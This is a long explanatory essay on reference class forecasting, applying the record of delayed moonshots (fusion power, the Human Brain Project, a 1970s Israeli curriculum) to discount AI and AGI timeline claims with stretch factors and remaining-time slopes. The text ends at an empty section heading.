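# Using the record of scientific moonshots to discount AI timeline claims

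## What it means to correct a forecast with past cases

A moonshot is a large, publicly announced research programme with an ambitious goal and usually a date for reaching it. The word comes from the programme that landed people on the Moon in 1969, but there have also been moonshots for fusion power, a simulated brain, genome-based medicine and a cure for cancer. Some met their dates, but many did not. A forecaster can use that history to correct a timeline claim, which is a statement that a given AI capability or effect will arrive by a given date, with or without a probability. This correction, called a discount, either lowers the probability that the claim comes true on time or pushes the date back. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s on why plans run late, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later made it a routine procedure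 for transport projects.

In 1976 Kahneman was working with a group of teachers and academics in Israel on a new school curriculum. The group expected to finish a draft in about two years, but the curriculum took eight. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Is the curriculum's delay a reason to doubt Hassabis's date?

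One textbook that was finished late should hardly change an AI timeline forecast. A large set of late projects that resembled AI research in the ways that matter would be stronger evidence, and most of the difficulty lies in finding such a set and working out how much weight to give it.

### The curriculum team

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes persuading education ministry officials that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. His team met on Friday afternoons for about a year, outlined the syllabus, wrote a couple of chapters and felt it was making good progress. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

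Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert on curriculum development, was one of those writing. Kahneman asked him how other teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox recalled, to his own surprise, that about 40 percent had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When asked to compare the present team with them, he rated it slightly below average. The team ignored his answers and carried on. It finished eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and the book went unused.

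Fox had answered the same question in two ways within a few minutes. His note on the slip of paper was an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the project itself. His recollection of the other teams gave an outside view, a forecast based on how similar projects turned out. Those teams formed a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one. A base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. For these teams, it was 60 percent for finishing at all and zero for finishing within two years.

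The range of "seven to ten years" makes the class look faster than it was, because it leaves out the teams that gave up. If the teams that finished were spread evenly across that range, half of all the teams, counting those that gave up, would have finished only after about nine and a half years.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report that became a 1979 paper of the same name, helps explain why an expert who knew all this still wrote down two years. It separates information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out, and finds that people rely on the first kind even when it is scanty and unreliable. The resulting habit of underestimating how long things take is called the planning fallacy. Part of the error comes from overlooking how small risks combine. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the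 weather stays good. If a schedule needs twenty things to go right, and each independently has a 95 percent chance, the chance that all of them do is about 36 percent. Planners who sense this add a margin, but usually too small a one, because they start from the original figure and do not move far from it. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) adds that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique, which gives them a reason not to look up the statistics on similar cases.

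The story can make the outside view look more precise than it is. Fox's figures were one man's recollections, and Kahneman himself calls their accuracy in this instance a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen class of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, which in this case was enough to show that the two-year forecast was far off.

### Three steps and a motorway

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out reference class forecasting in three steps:

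1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the new one.
2. Obtain the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

Britain's transport department adopted the method in 2004. For roads, it had a class of 172 completed projects and data on how far each had overrun its budget. Suppose planners estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million. Based on the past overruns, they would need to budget £115 million for an even chance of overspending, £132 million to reduce that chance to one in five, and £145 million to reduce it to one in ten.

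A single record yields several corrections, and which one to use depends on what outcome the user fears. A median delay is of limited use to a road builder, who worries about projects that cost far more than planned. It is also of limited use to someone preparing for the dangers of advanced AI, who may worry about the opposite end of the distribution, where the technology arrives on time.

Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller uplift only to managers with evidence that they estimate better than the people who planned the projects in the reference class. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied this rule in 2004 when it reviewed the business case for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters put the capital cost at about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. Based on past rail projects, the budget needed to be £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within it and £400 million for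 an 80 percent chance. Arup considered whether the promoters should get a smaller uplift and found the case for it weak. Anyone who says that AI developers forecast better than the leaders of earlier programmes did would need the same kind of evidence.

The British uplifts apply the record of the class in full. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a correction that leaves more room for what the forecaster knows about the particular case:

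corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (forecaster's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions of this kind and what later happened. The corrected forecast equals the forecaster's estimate when ρ is 1 and the class average when ρ is 0. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000 on average. With ρ at 0.6, the corrected figure is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. Knowledge of the case has even less effect on the range of likely outcomes. With ρ at 0.4, the range for one book should be only 8 percent narrower than the range for all such books. They suggested the procedure but said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

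For moonshots, ρ is the hard term to estimate, because the leader of a twenty-year programme may get only one result in a career. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, and Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which forecasters judged their own uncertainty very well.

They also anticipated an objection that applies directly to AI: this kind of correction pulls every forecast toward the average, so corrected forecasts will almost never fall outside the range of past experience. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of titles, but it is less reassuring when there is only one case and missing the exception would do more harm than any number of false alarms.

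Some questions seem to have no reference class. Kahneman and Tversky's example is the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, which they call "essentially unique", and moonshots promise this sort of thing. Elsewhere in the same report they offer a partial solution, which is to change the units. The costs of two development projects in different technologies may not be sensibly comparable, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are, because those percentages reflect how realistic the planning was. The same method works for time. Fusion reactors and brain simulations have little in common as engineering, but both have a promised date that can be compared with the result.

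The obvious reference class can also be the wrong one. Collins's *The outside view* quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's example of a chemical company planning an olefin plant with a new processing technology. The manager would instinctively compare it with existing olefin plants. Other chemical plants built with new technologies may be a better guide, since the novelty of the process may matter more than the product. People disagree in the same way about whether AI belongs with the moonshots.

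### What would count as arrival

We can judge whether a forecast was right only if we agree on what it predicted, and people disagree about what counts as AGI. Hassabis defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In October 2026 he was still waiting for a system that met his standard. OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra the month before with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company's president, Greg Brockman, conceded at the same briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Specialists dispute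 that the era has begun, as the title of Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) indicates. Someone who predicted in 2023 that AGI would arrive in three years could now claim to be right by Brockman's standard, but would be wrong by Hassabis's.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term refers to AI's consequences, whereas AGI refers to its abilities. Hassabis tends to treat the two together. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports him saying in June that the impact would be ten times that of the industrial revolution and come ten times as fast. But either could arrive first. A system might match people at every cognitive task years before it transforms the economy, because clinical trials, factories and power lines take time. Narrower systems might also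 transform the economy without ever passing the Einstein test.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made claims of both sorts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he expects "Powerful AI", which he likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, if scaling laws hold for another year or two. (Scaling laws describe how models become more capable with more computing power.) This is a conditional claim about capability. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. That would require good enough models, and then a great deal would have to happen outside AI companies.

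Science programmes have the same division. A deliverable is something the programme itself builds or measures, such as a genome sequence. A downstream goal is a benefit people expect to follow from it, such as new cures. AGI resembles a deliverable, and transformative AI resembles a downstream goal, so a record of deliverables arriving promptly is weak evidence about whether the transformation will too.

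### How to judge a case

To use an old promise as evidence, a forecaster has to establish who made it, what they promised and by when, what funding it depended on, whether the project itself was supposed to deliver the result or the result was only expected to follow from the project's work, and what happened.

It matters who made a forecast, because not all bad forecasts are honest mistakes. In *Delusions of Success*, a comment on Lovallo and Kahneman, Flyvbjerg (2013) argues that the pair underrate how often forecasts are deliberately "cooked" to get ventures started. His evidence comes from transport projects. Innocent errors should scatter around zero and shrink as planners learn, but *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) found that costs ran over in nine projects out of ten, with no improvement in seventy years. Self-deception could produce much of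 the same pattern, and Flyvbjerg allows that the two often occur together. We can discount a forecast without knowing the motive behind it, provided the past cases come from the same kind of forecaster. Promises made by people seeking money are a fair guide to other promises of that kind, but a worse guide to the estimate of an outside forecaster who isn't seeking any.

Funding conditions matter because a promise of a reactor in twenty years, given a certain budget, is not clearly broken if the budget never came. Many conditions are left unstated. Kahneman and Tversky observe that experts tend to assume normal circumstances and to say that their forecasts no longer apply if those change. Amodei's disease forecast is an odd example, because the same essay also argues for slowing the pace at which AI models improve.

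| | Curriculum team, 1976 | Hassabis, October 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Complete draft of a textbook | AGI | Cures for most major diseases (as a possibility) |
| By when | About two years | Two to three years | Five to ten years |
| Funding condition | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Kind | Deliverable | Closer to a deliverable | Downstream goal |
| Outcome | Eight years; book unused | Open | Open |

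The curriculum team got its deliverable, late. The downstream goal, pupils who reason better about uncertainty, never had a chance.

### Measuring delay

The stretch factor is the actual time taken divided by the time forecast:

- The curriculum team forecast two years and took eight, so its stretch factor is 8 ÷ 2 = 4.
- A team that forecast ten years and took ten has a stretch factor of 1.

Multiplying the middle of Hassabis's range by a factor of 4 would turn two and a half years into ten and move AGI to late 2036. One textbook is too little evidence to support that date, but the calculation is the same whichever reference class supplies the factor.

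Many moonshots still have not met their goal, so we know only a lower bound on their delay. These are called censored cases. If a programme promised a result in 20 years and has none after 50, its stretch factor is at least 2.5 and may turn out to be infinite. Leaving such cases out would repeat the mistake of ignoring the 40 percent of teams that gave up.

Where the same people have restated their forecast over the years, there is a second measure. The remaining-time slope is the change in the stated number of years to the goal, per calendar year:

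- An institute says 20 years in 2000 and 10 years in 2010. The slope is (10 − 20) ÷ 10 = −1, which is on schedule.
- Another says 20 years in 2000 and 20 years in 2010. The slope is 0, and the goal is always equally far away.

If a slope between those values holds steady, it implies a stretch factor. At −0.5, the remaining time falls by half a year each year, so a forecast of 20 years becomes 40 and the stretch factor is 2.

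Hassabis's forecasts this year moved in the opposite direction. 澎湃新闻 gives his range as three to five years in June and two to three in October. The midpoint fell by a year and a half in four months, a slope of about −4.5, and the implied date moved up from mid-2030 to spring 2029. This slope is very unreliable because it rests on two rounded ranges only four months apart, and Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different figures for what Hassabis said earlier in the year. The slope also measures only how a forecaster's stated expectations change. A steep negative slope could mean that the work is going well or that the forecaster has become more excited.

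## Fusion power

Physicists have been predicting when fusion power will arrive since the 1950s, so the record is long enough to calculate both stretch factors and remaining-time slopes. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. Most reactor designs use deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, at temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius, where the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. A plasma experiment only has to make this gas and hold it together for a while. Some machines do this with magnets, most often in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak, and others crush a tiny fuel pellet with lasers. Breakeven is the point at which the fusion reactions release as much energy as went into heating the fuel, and anything beyond that is net energy gain. A power plant has to go much further and produce more electricity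 than the whole site consumes, reliably and for years. A demonstration plant is a first working version, which need not compete on price.

### Promises from 1955 to 1990

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that fusion would be producing useful electricity by 1975. According to Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955), some scientists there thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, would say only that fusion was a long-range project. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reports that when someone asked Bhabha at the next Geneva conference how much longer it would take, he kept to his original date, joking "Twenty minus two".

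The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, quotes a weaker version of Bhabha's prediction, that someone would find a method for the controlled release of fusion energy within 20 years. It suggests that this came true in a sense, because by then tokamaks had confined a plasma at 1 keV, or roughly 10 million degrees. A reactor needs about ten times that temperature. Bhabha was talking about electricity, so his forecast doesn't count as a hit.

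At least one announcement of success was also premature. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of British nuclear research, told reporters he was "90 percent certain" that neutrons from a machine called Zeta came from fusion. The Zeta team had to withdraw the claim less than four months later, as ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018) recounts. The American physicist Lyman Spitzer had already pointed out that the numbers did not fit the theory.

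Early expectations in the United States were even more optimistic. *Fusion* (GAO, 1979), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes predictions from the 1950s of a demonstration reactor within ten years. By 1968, forecasts had become more cautious and their timelines longer. *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* (Temming, 2018) reprints David Rose's 1968 forecast that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, between about 1993 and 2003.

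The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), in its most fully developed version, aimed for a demonstration plant in 1998. Congress wrote the goal of a demonstration plant into law four years later, and Carter's *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980) gave the date as 2000. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee, a panel of senior scientists and engineers, recommended in its *Final Report* (1990) a programme that would have a demonstration plant running by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040.

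No fusion plant has yet supplied a grid, so all of these are censored cases.

| Forecast | Promise | Due | Years ahead | Stretch factor by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955 | Useful electricity | 1975 | 20 | At least 3.6 |
| Rose, 1968 | Power on the grid | 1993–2003 | 25–35 | At least 1.7 |
| US plan, 1976 | Demonstration plant | 1998 | 22 | At least 2.3 |
| US Act, 1980 | Demonstration plant | 2000 | 20 | At least 2.3 |
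| US panel, 1990 | Demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 | At least 1.0 |

The last column makes recent forecasters look better than their record justifies. The 1990 panel's bound is only 1.0 because its date has only just passed. The rows are also not independent, since the 1980 date came from the 1976 plan. The comparison between 1976 and 1990 is still informative. Over that period, the stated distance to a demonstration plant grew from 22 years to 35, a slope of about +0.9 years for each year that passed.

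### Did the money fail, or the forecast?

Fusion researchers have a good reply to this, which is that their dates depended on budgets that never came. The 1976 planners were unusually open about this. Others would decide how much the country needed fusion and what it would pay, so the planners drew up five schedules, which they called "logics", each with its own level of funding. GAO later listed the target dates for each. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 until the demonstration plant starts up.

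| Schedule | Pace | Demonstration plant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Steady research | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

By these figures, the slower Logic II costs more than Logic IV because its laboratories have to be kept running for twelve more years. The planners also allowed for technical trouble. The plant in Logic III could be delayed to 2004 if the 1979 review of tokamaks led to a postponement, and it might not run until 2007 if a less developed design were chosen instead.

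Funding fell short almost at once. GAO found that the magnetic fusion programme received 7 percent less than its managers requested in 1977 and 28 percent less in 1978. By 1979 officials were conceding that they would miss the Logic III milestones.

In October 1980 the U.S. Congress tried to get fusion back on schedule by passing the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which called for an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Congress stated in the Act that funds, rather than technical barriers, were limiting progress, and that the budget would have to double within seven years. But the Act authorised money only for 1981. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

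GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) shows how quickly the effort faltered. Under the Act, the 1983 budget should have been $616 million. The programme got $466 million, and the department dropped the engineering device and the demonstration plant for a single intermediate-size test reactor. The gap was wider against Logic III of the 1976 plan, which required $715 million in 1983, in 1978 dollars. The actual budget was worth a little over $300 million in the same dollars.

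Funding got worse in the 1990s, as Dean (2004) describes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. Congress cut magnetic fusion from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996, or roughly $100 million at 1978 consumer prices. Logic III had called for $852 million that year. The government closed its largest tokamak in 1997 and for a time withdrew from the international project to build the next one. Its advisers drew up a restructured programme with no target date. Dean has an interest in this story because he chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, but the budget figures are not in dispute. The plan relied on a series of increasingly large machines, and the United States built only the first.

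So the defence works for the demonstration plant. Nobody tested whether physicists could have built one by 1998 with the money they asked for, so the missed date is weak evidence about their technical judgement.

Lack of money is a weaker explanation for the delays in milestones that fusion researchers did have the funding to attempt. GAO's 1979 report lists what officials had told Congress about breakeven. Early on, they thought it possible in the 1960s. In 1973 they said the programme was slightly ahead of schedule and would reach breakeven in the late 1970s, and by 1979 they expected it in the mid-1980s. The expected wait was therefore about six years in both 1973 and 1979, while the annual budget for all fusion research rose from about $75 million to an estimated $500 million. GAO attributed the slippage to problems with particular reactor concepts, which had forced researchers to switch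 to others. It also warned that it was too early to assume anyone had identified all the problems, and asked the Secretary of Energy to stop overstating fusion's prospects in budget requests.

The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton is the best test of the defence for magnetic fusion, because the government did build it. In four of the five logics, planners scheduled proof of scientific feasibility, meaning net energy gain, for 1981. According to GAO, budget cuts delayed the machine's completion by less than two years. Dean reports only that it and its European and Japanese counterparts achieved conditions "approximating" breakeven. When the machine closed in 1997, the five-year forecast was still unmet 21 years after it was made, so the stretch factor was at least 4.2. That is worse than the result for the demonstration plant, where money was the obvious obstacle.

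Forecasters can learn two separate things from this: how often sponsors fund what a plan requires, and how long the work takes when they do. Fusion's funding record is poor, but this matters less for AI, which has recently had abundant investment. Only the machines that were funded provide evidence of how long the work takes. Anyone who quotes a promise that depended on funding as if it were unconditional will blame scientists for decisions that Congress made. But policymakers who relied on the date alone were wrong either way, and a forecast meant for them should have included the chance that the money would not arrive.

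GAO also recorded a forecast that has held up better. In 1979, officials expected commercial reactors to supply significant amounts of energy sometime between 2025 and 2050, a period that has only just begun. The same department was promising breakeven within a few years, but it was much more cautious about commercial power, the result that mattered to consumers.

### Is fusion always 30 years away?

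According to a well-known joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be, which would mean a slope of 0 for the predicted wait against the field's age. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, gives a bleaker version based on 60 years in the field. When the research was 10 years old, a reactor was 10 years away, and when it was 20 years old, a reactor was 20 years away. Now it may be more than 50. If the pattern held exactly, the slope would be +1. However, Turchi is recalling briefings he attended, and the dated plans don't follow the pattern closely. In 1955, when the American programme was four years old, Bhabha said fusion was 20 years away. In 1976, when the programme was 25 years old, its main plan put a demonstration plant 22 years away.

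Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tried to measure the slope from published statements. They searched three academic databases for phrases such as "years away", followed up references, and collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022, including research papers, technical reports and magazine articles. From each one they took the number of years to a demonstration or commercial plant, using the middle value where the source gave a range. They did not present this as a systematic review, and they warn that they may have missed relevant publications.

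They conclude that the joke is wrong, "technically speaking", and give four distances at ten-year steps. The implied dates are simple additions.

| Year of statement | Stated distance | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Over the thirty years the distance fell by only a year and a half, a slope of −0.05, so on these figures the joke is very nearly right. All of the improvement is in the last row, between 2012 and 2022, when the slope was −1.0, meaning the expected date stopped moving. Takeda and colleagues see this as accelerating progress and suggest that experimental milestones and private companies both contributed.

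The four numbers are points on a smooth curve that the researchers fitted to the statements about demonstration plants, so they don't represent what a group of scientists said in each of those years. A straight line through the same statements has a slope of −0.25, and for commercial plants the slope is −0.43. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two figures, but the results table and the next sentence have them the right way round.) Neither slope is statistically significant. If there were no trend, chance would produce slopes this large about one time in five for demonstration plants and one time in six for commercial ones.

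If those slopes held, the stretch factors would be about 4 for a demonstration plant and 2.3 for a commercial one. But when extended, the line for demonstration plants reaches zero in about 2105 and the line for commercial plants around 2100, which implausibly puts commercial fusion five years before its demonstration. The fitted curve for demonstration plants reaches zero in about 2031, and data that allow both 2031 and 2105 are not much use for choosing a date.

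Another problem with the data is that about a dozen entries are versions of the joke that fusion is "always 50 years away." Takeda and colleagues counted a quoted joke as a forecast, reasoning that an author who chooses to repeat it probably shares the sentiment. They therefore recorded Francis Chen's 2011 book on fusion as a forecast of 50 years, even though Chen wanted to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away.

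This could have affected the result for commercial plants, the category that includes most of the jokes. The number of years in the quoted versions is 25 or 30 in 1986, 50 between 1996 and 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 onwards. The researchers found the same rise and fall in expert opinion, so some of their trend may come from changes in how people tell the joke.

Several of the serious entries are doubtful too:

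- A target of 2025 for a demonstration plant appears as a forecast from 2005. It comes from Dean's history, where he was describing what the 1990 panel had recommended. Dean's own view was that American policy no longer had any timetable.
- A 2020 article about the first burning plasma, expected in 2035 at the earliest, appears as a forecast of a demonstration plant. A burning plasma is an experiment, with no need to generate electricity.
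- A book by Garry McCracken and Peter Stott appears twice, in its 2005 and 2012 editions. Both promise power on the grid within 30 years.

The last of these is at least a fair example of a slope of 0, though possibly only because nobody updated the sentence.

Neither −0.25 nor −0.43 should be given much weight. The fitted figures for demonstration plants show the goal moving further away between 1992 and 2012, with a slope of about +0.4, and earlier American plans were slipping even faster. The improvement since then may be real, but many of the recent statements reflect company and government targets whose dates have not yet passed. Even a steady slope near zero would not prove that fusion will never come. Turchi points out that engineers used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. He thinks it helped that they could build and test new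 versions quickly and cheaply, which has rarely been possible with fusion machines.

### Lasers that worked, late

Laser fusion provides the only completed case in this history. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired about 2 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got about 3 megajoules of fusion energy back. The shot achieved ignition, meaning the reaction largely heated itself, and passed breakeven as officials had defined it in the 1970s.

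GAO reports that in 1975 officials told Congress to expect laser breakeven during the 1978 budget year, and that by 1979 they expected it between 1984 and 1988. The 1990 panel thought an upgraded laser could demonstrate ignition before 2000. In 2004, Dean wrote that the National Ignition Facility, then under construction, was aiming for ignition around 2010.

| Forecast made | Years forecast | Years taken | Stretch factor |
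|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3 | 47 | About 16 |
| 1979 | 5–9 | 43 | About 6 |
| 1990 | 10 | 32 | About 3 |
| 2004 | 6 | 18 | 3 |

The forecasts improved as the goal came closer, but even the last one was too short by a factor of three. Lack of money is a weak explanation for these errors. The weapons programme paid for the work, and Dean says this work fared considerably better than magnetic fusion after 1980. The 1990 forecast did depend on Congress approving a laser upgrade, but in 2004 the machine was already under construction.

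The computer scientist Danny Hillis, an outsider to fusion research, bet publicly that an experiment would show a net gain from fusion by the end of 2020. Long Now's *A Fusion Breakthrough* calls the prediction premature, though it missed by only two years.

Even after ignition, laser fusion was still far from supplying electricity to the grid. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver those 2 megajoules of light. The researchers GAO consulted in 1979 estimated that a power plant would need a gain of more than 20 from each pellet, fire around ten times a second, and use between 100,000 and a million pellets a day. The 2022 shot achieved a gain of about 1.5. Ignition was a deliverable and was achieved, but the downstream goal of generating electricity needs a different kind of laser and a pellet factory.

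### The dates still open

The largest magnetic project is ITER, a tokamak that an international partnership is building in France. It grew out of a summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and its members spent the 1990s designing it without agreeing to build it. When they signed a construction agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. By 2018, as Temming reported, that date had moved to 2025. In 2024 the project postponed the start of research to 2034, with deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039.

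In both 2006 and 2024, then, ITER was scheduled to start ten years later, which gives a slope of 0. If it keeps to the new date, its stretch factor will be 2.8. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 2034 machine is meant to be more complete than the one that would have started first under the old schedule. But the members did pay for construction, so ITER is further evidence that money alone does not keep fusion projects on time. ITER is an experiment and will not supply electricity.

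Public programmes now expect their first power plants around 2040. The British government's STEP plant, for example, is due to start up about then, according to Culham Campus' *Reaching for the stars*. Private companies expect to generate power sooner. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, in which three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. Helion, an American company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant planned for 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology spin-off, announced plans in 2024 for a Virginia plant that would deliver power in the early 2030s.

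These companies might do better than the public programmes did. Turchi, who works at a fusion start-up, argues that smaller and cheaper machines would let engineers learn faster. But the companies need investors, and forecasts made to raise money deserve the suspicion that Flyvbjerg applied to transport projects. Helion's deadline, five years from 2023, will be the first to arrive. If its plant took three times as long as forecast, as ignition did after 2004, it would open in 2038.

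## Simulating and mapping the brain

Fusion forecasters at least agreed that success meant electricity. A promise to put a brain in a computer is harder to check, because it can refer to three different achievements:

- A wiring map, or connectome, shows which nerve cells (neurons) connect to which others, through junctions called synapses. Researchers slice a dead brain very thinly, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each cell from one slice to the next.
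- A running simulation is a program in which model neurons exchange signals. Its wiring can come from a real brain, from statistics or from guesswork.
- A validated simulation is one that researchers have shown to act like the living animal, including in situations they did not use to build it.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) is stricter still. It reserves the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. By its definition, a language model trained on a person's diary falls short. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one.

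Their survey gives the position in September 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Running simulation | Match to the living animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Nearly complete since 1986 | Whole nervous system | Crawling, steering by smell |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Whole brain | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain, mostly unchecked | Pieces of cortex | Some responses to images |
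| Human | About 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% | Whole brain, with simplified neurons and estimated wiring | Rough match to brain scans |

The last row looks odd because researchers have simulated as many neurons as a human brain has while knowing almost none of its wiring. On the loosest definition, this counts as simulating a human brain. Lu and colleagues ran their model on about 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs), at least 65 times slower than real time, and estimated its connections from scans that divide the brain into 3-millimetre cubes.

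### Ten years away in 2009 and in 2013

In July 2009 Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who directed the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, told the TED Global conference in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a human brain and "we can do it in 10 years" (Fildes, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*). He said that if the work succeeded, he would send a hologram to give a talk at TED. The project had begun in 2005, and according to New Atlas, his team had already simulated elements of a rat's brain.

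Three years later, the summary printed with an article by Markram (2012) suggested more vaguely that by 2020 digital brains might represent the workings of "a single brain cell or even the whole brain", a range so wide that almost any outcome would fit it. In 2013 the European Union made his Human Brain Project one of its first two "flagships", its largest kind of research programme. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) reports that Markram said at the time that the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at a cellular level within a decade.

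The goal was forecast to be ten years away in both 2009 and 2013, which gives a remaining-time slope of 0, though from only two statements. Nobody had built such a brain by September 2025, so the stretch factors are at least 1.6 for the first forecast and 1.2 for the second.

The project's written promises were more careful than Markram's public statements, which were the source of the ten-year date. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the goal in the original grant proposal, which was to build computing infrastructure for brain researchers around the world and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The quoted goal has no date. The consortium's 2012 summary, reprinted in the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, also puts "technical foundations" first, followed by new understanding, treatments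 and computers.

Those statements may still have helped win the money. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the project, told Scientific American it was unclear whether anyone would have funded it without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, Markram's date is suspect for the same reason as the transport forecasts Flyvbjerg distrusts.

### The protest and the budget

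In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee cut much of its research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour. Eighteen laboratories left. In July more than 150 scientists sent the European Commission a letter attacking the project's management and scientific direction, and Scientific American reports that signatures soon passed 800. Peter Dayan, who ran a computational neuroscience unit at University College London, told the Guardian that the aim of building a larger simulation of the human brain was "radically premature" (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2020).

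Some of the protesters had lost funding and so had an interest in the outcome, but they were right about the simulation nine years before the deadline. A policymaker in 2014 could have learned that the date was doubtful by asking neuroscientists outside the project, without any statistics on past moonshots.

In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger one. The following month a mediation committee told the project to choose a few concrete objectives it could achieve in the time available, and to bring back cognitive neuroscience. The project then put more effort into shared tools. It opened six computing platforms in 2016 and later combined them into EBRAINS, an online service that gives researchers brain data, models and time on supercomputers.

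The project's backers had promised it €1 billion, but it received €607 million. Scientific American attributes €406 million of that to the EU, while Pipa and colleagues count the whole sum as EU funding. Markram could therefore point to a funding shortfall, the same defence as the fusion planners, but it is weaker here because the full budget would not have paid for the data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting the errors in a wiring map of one mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion, and a human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons.

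### Two verdicts on the same project

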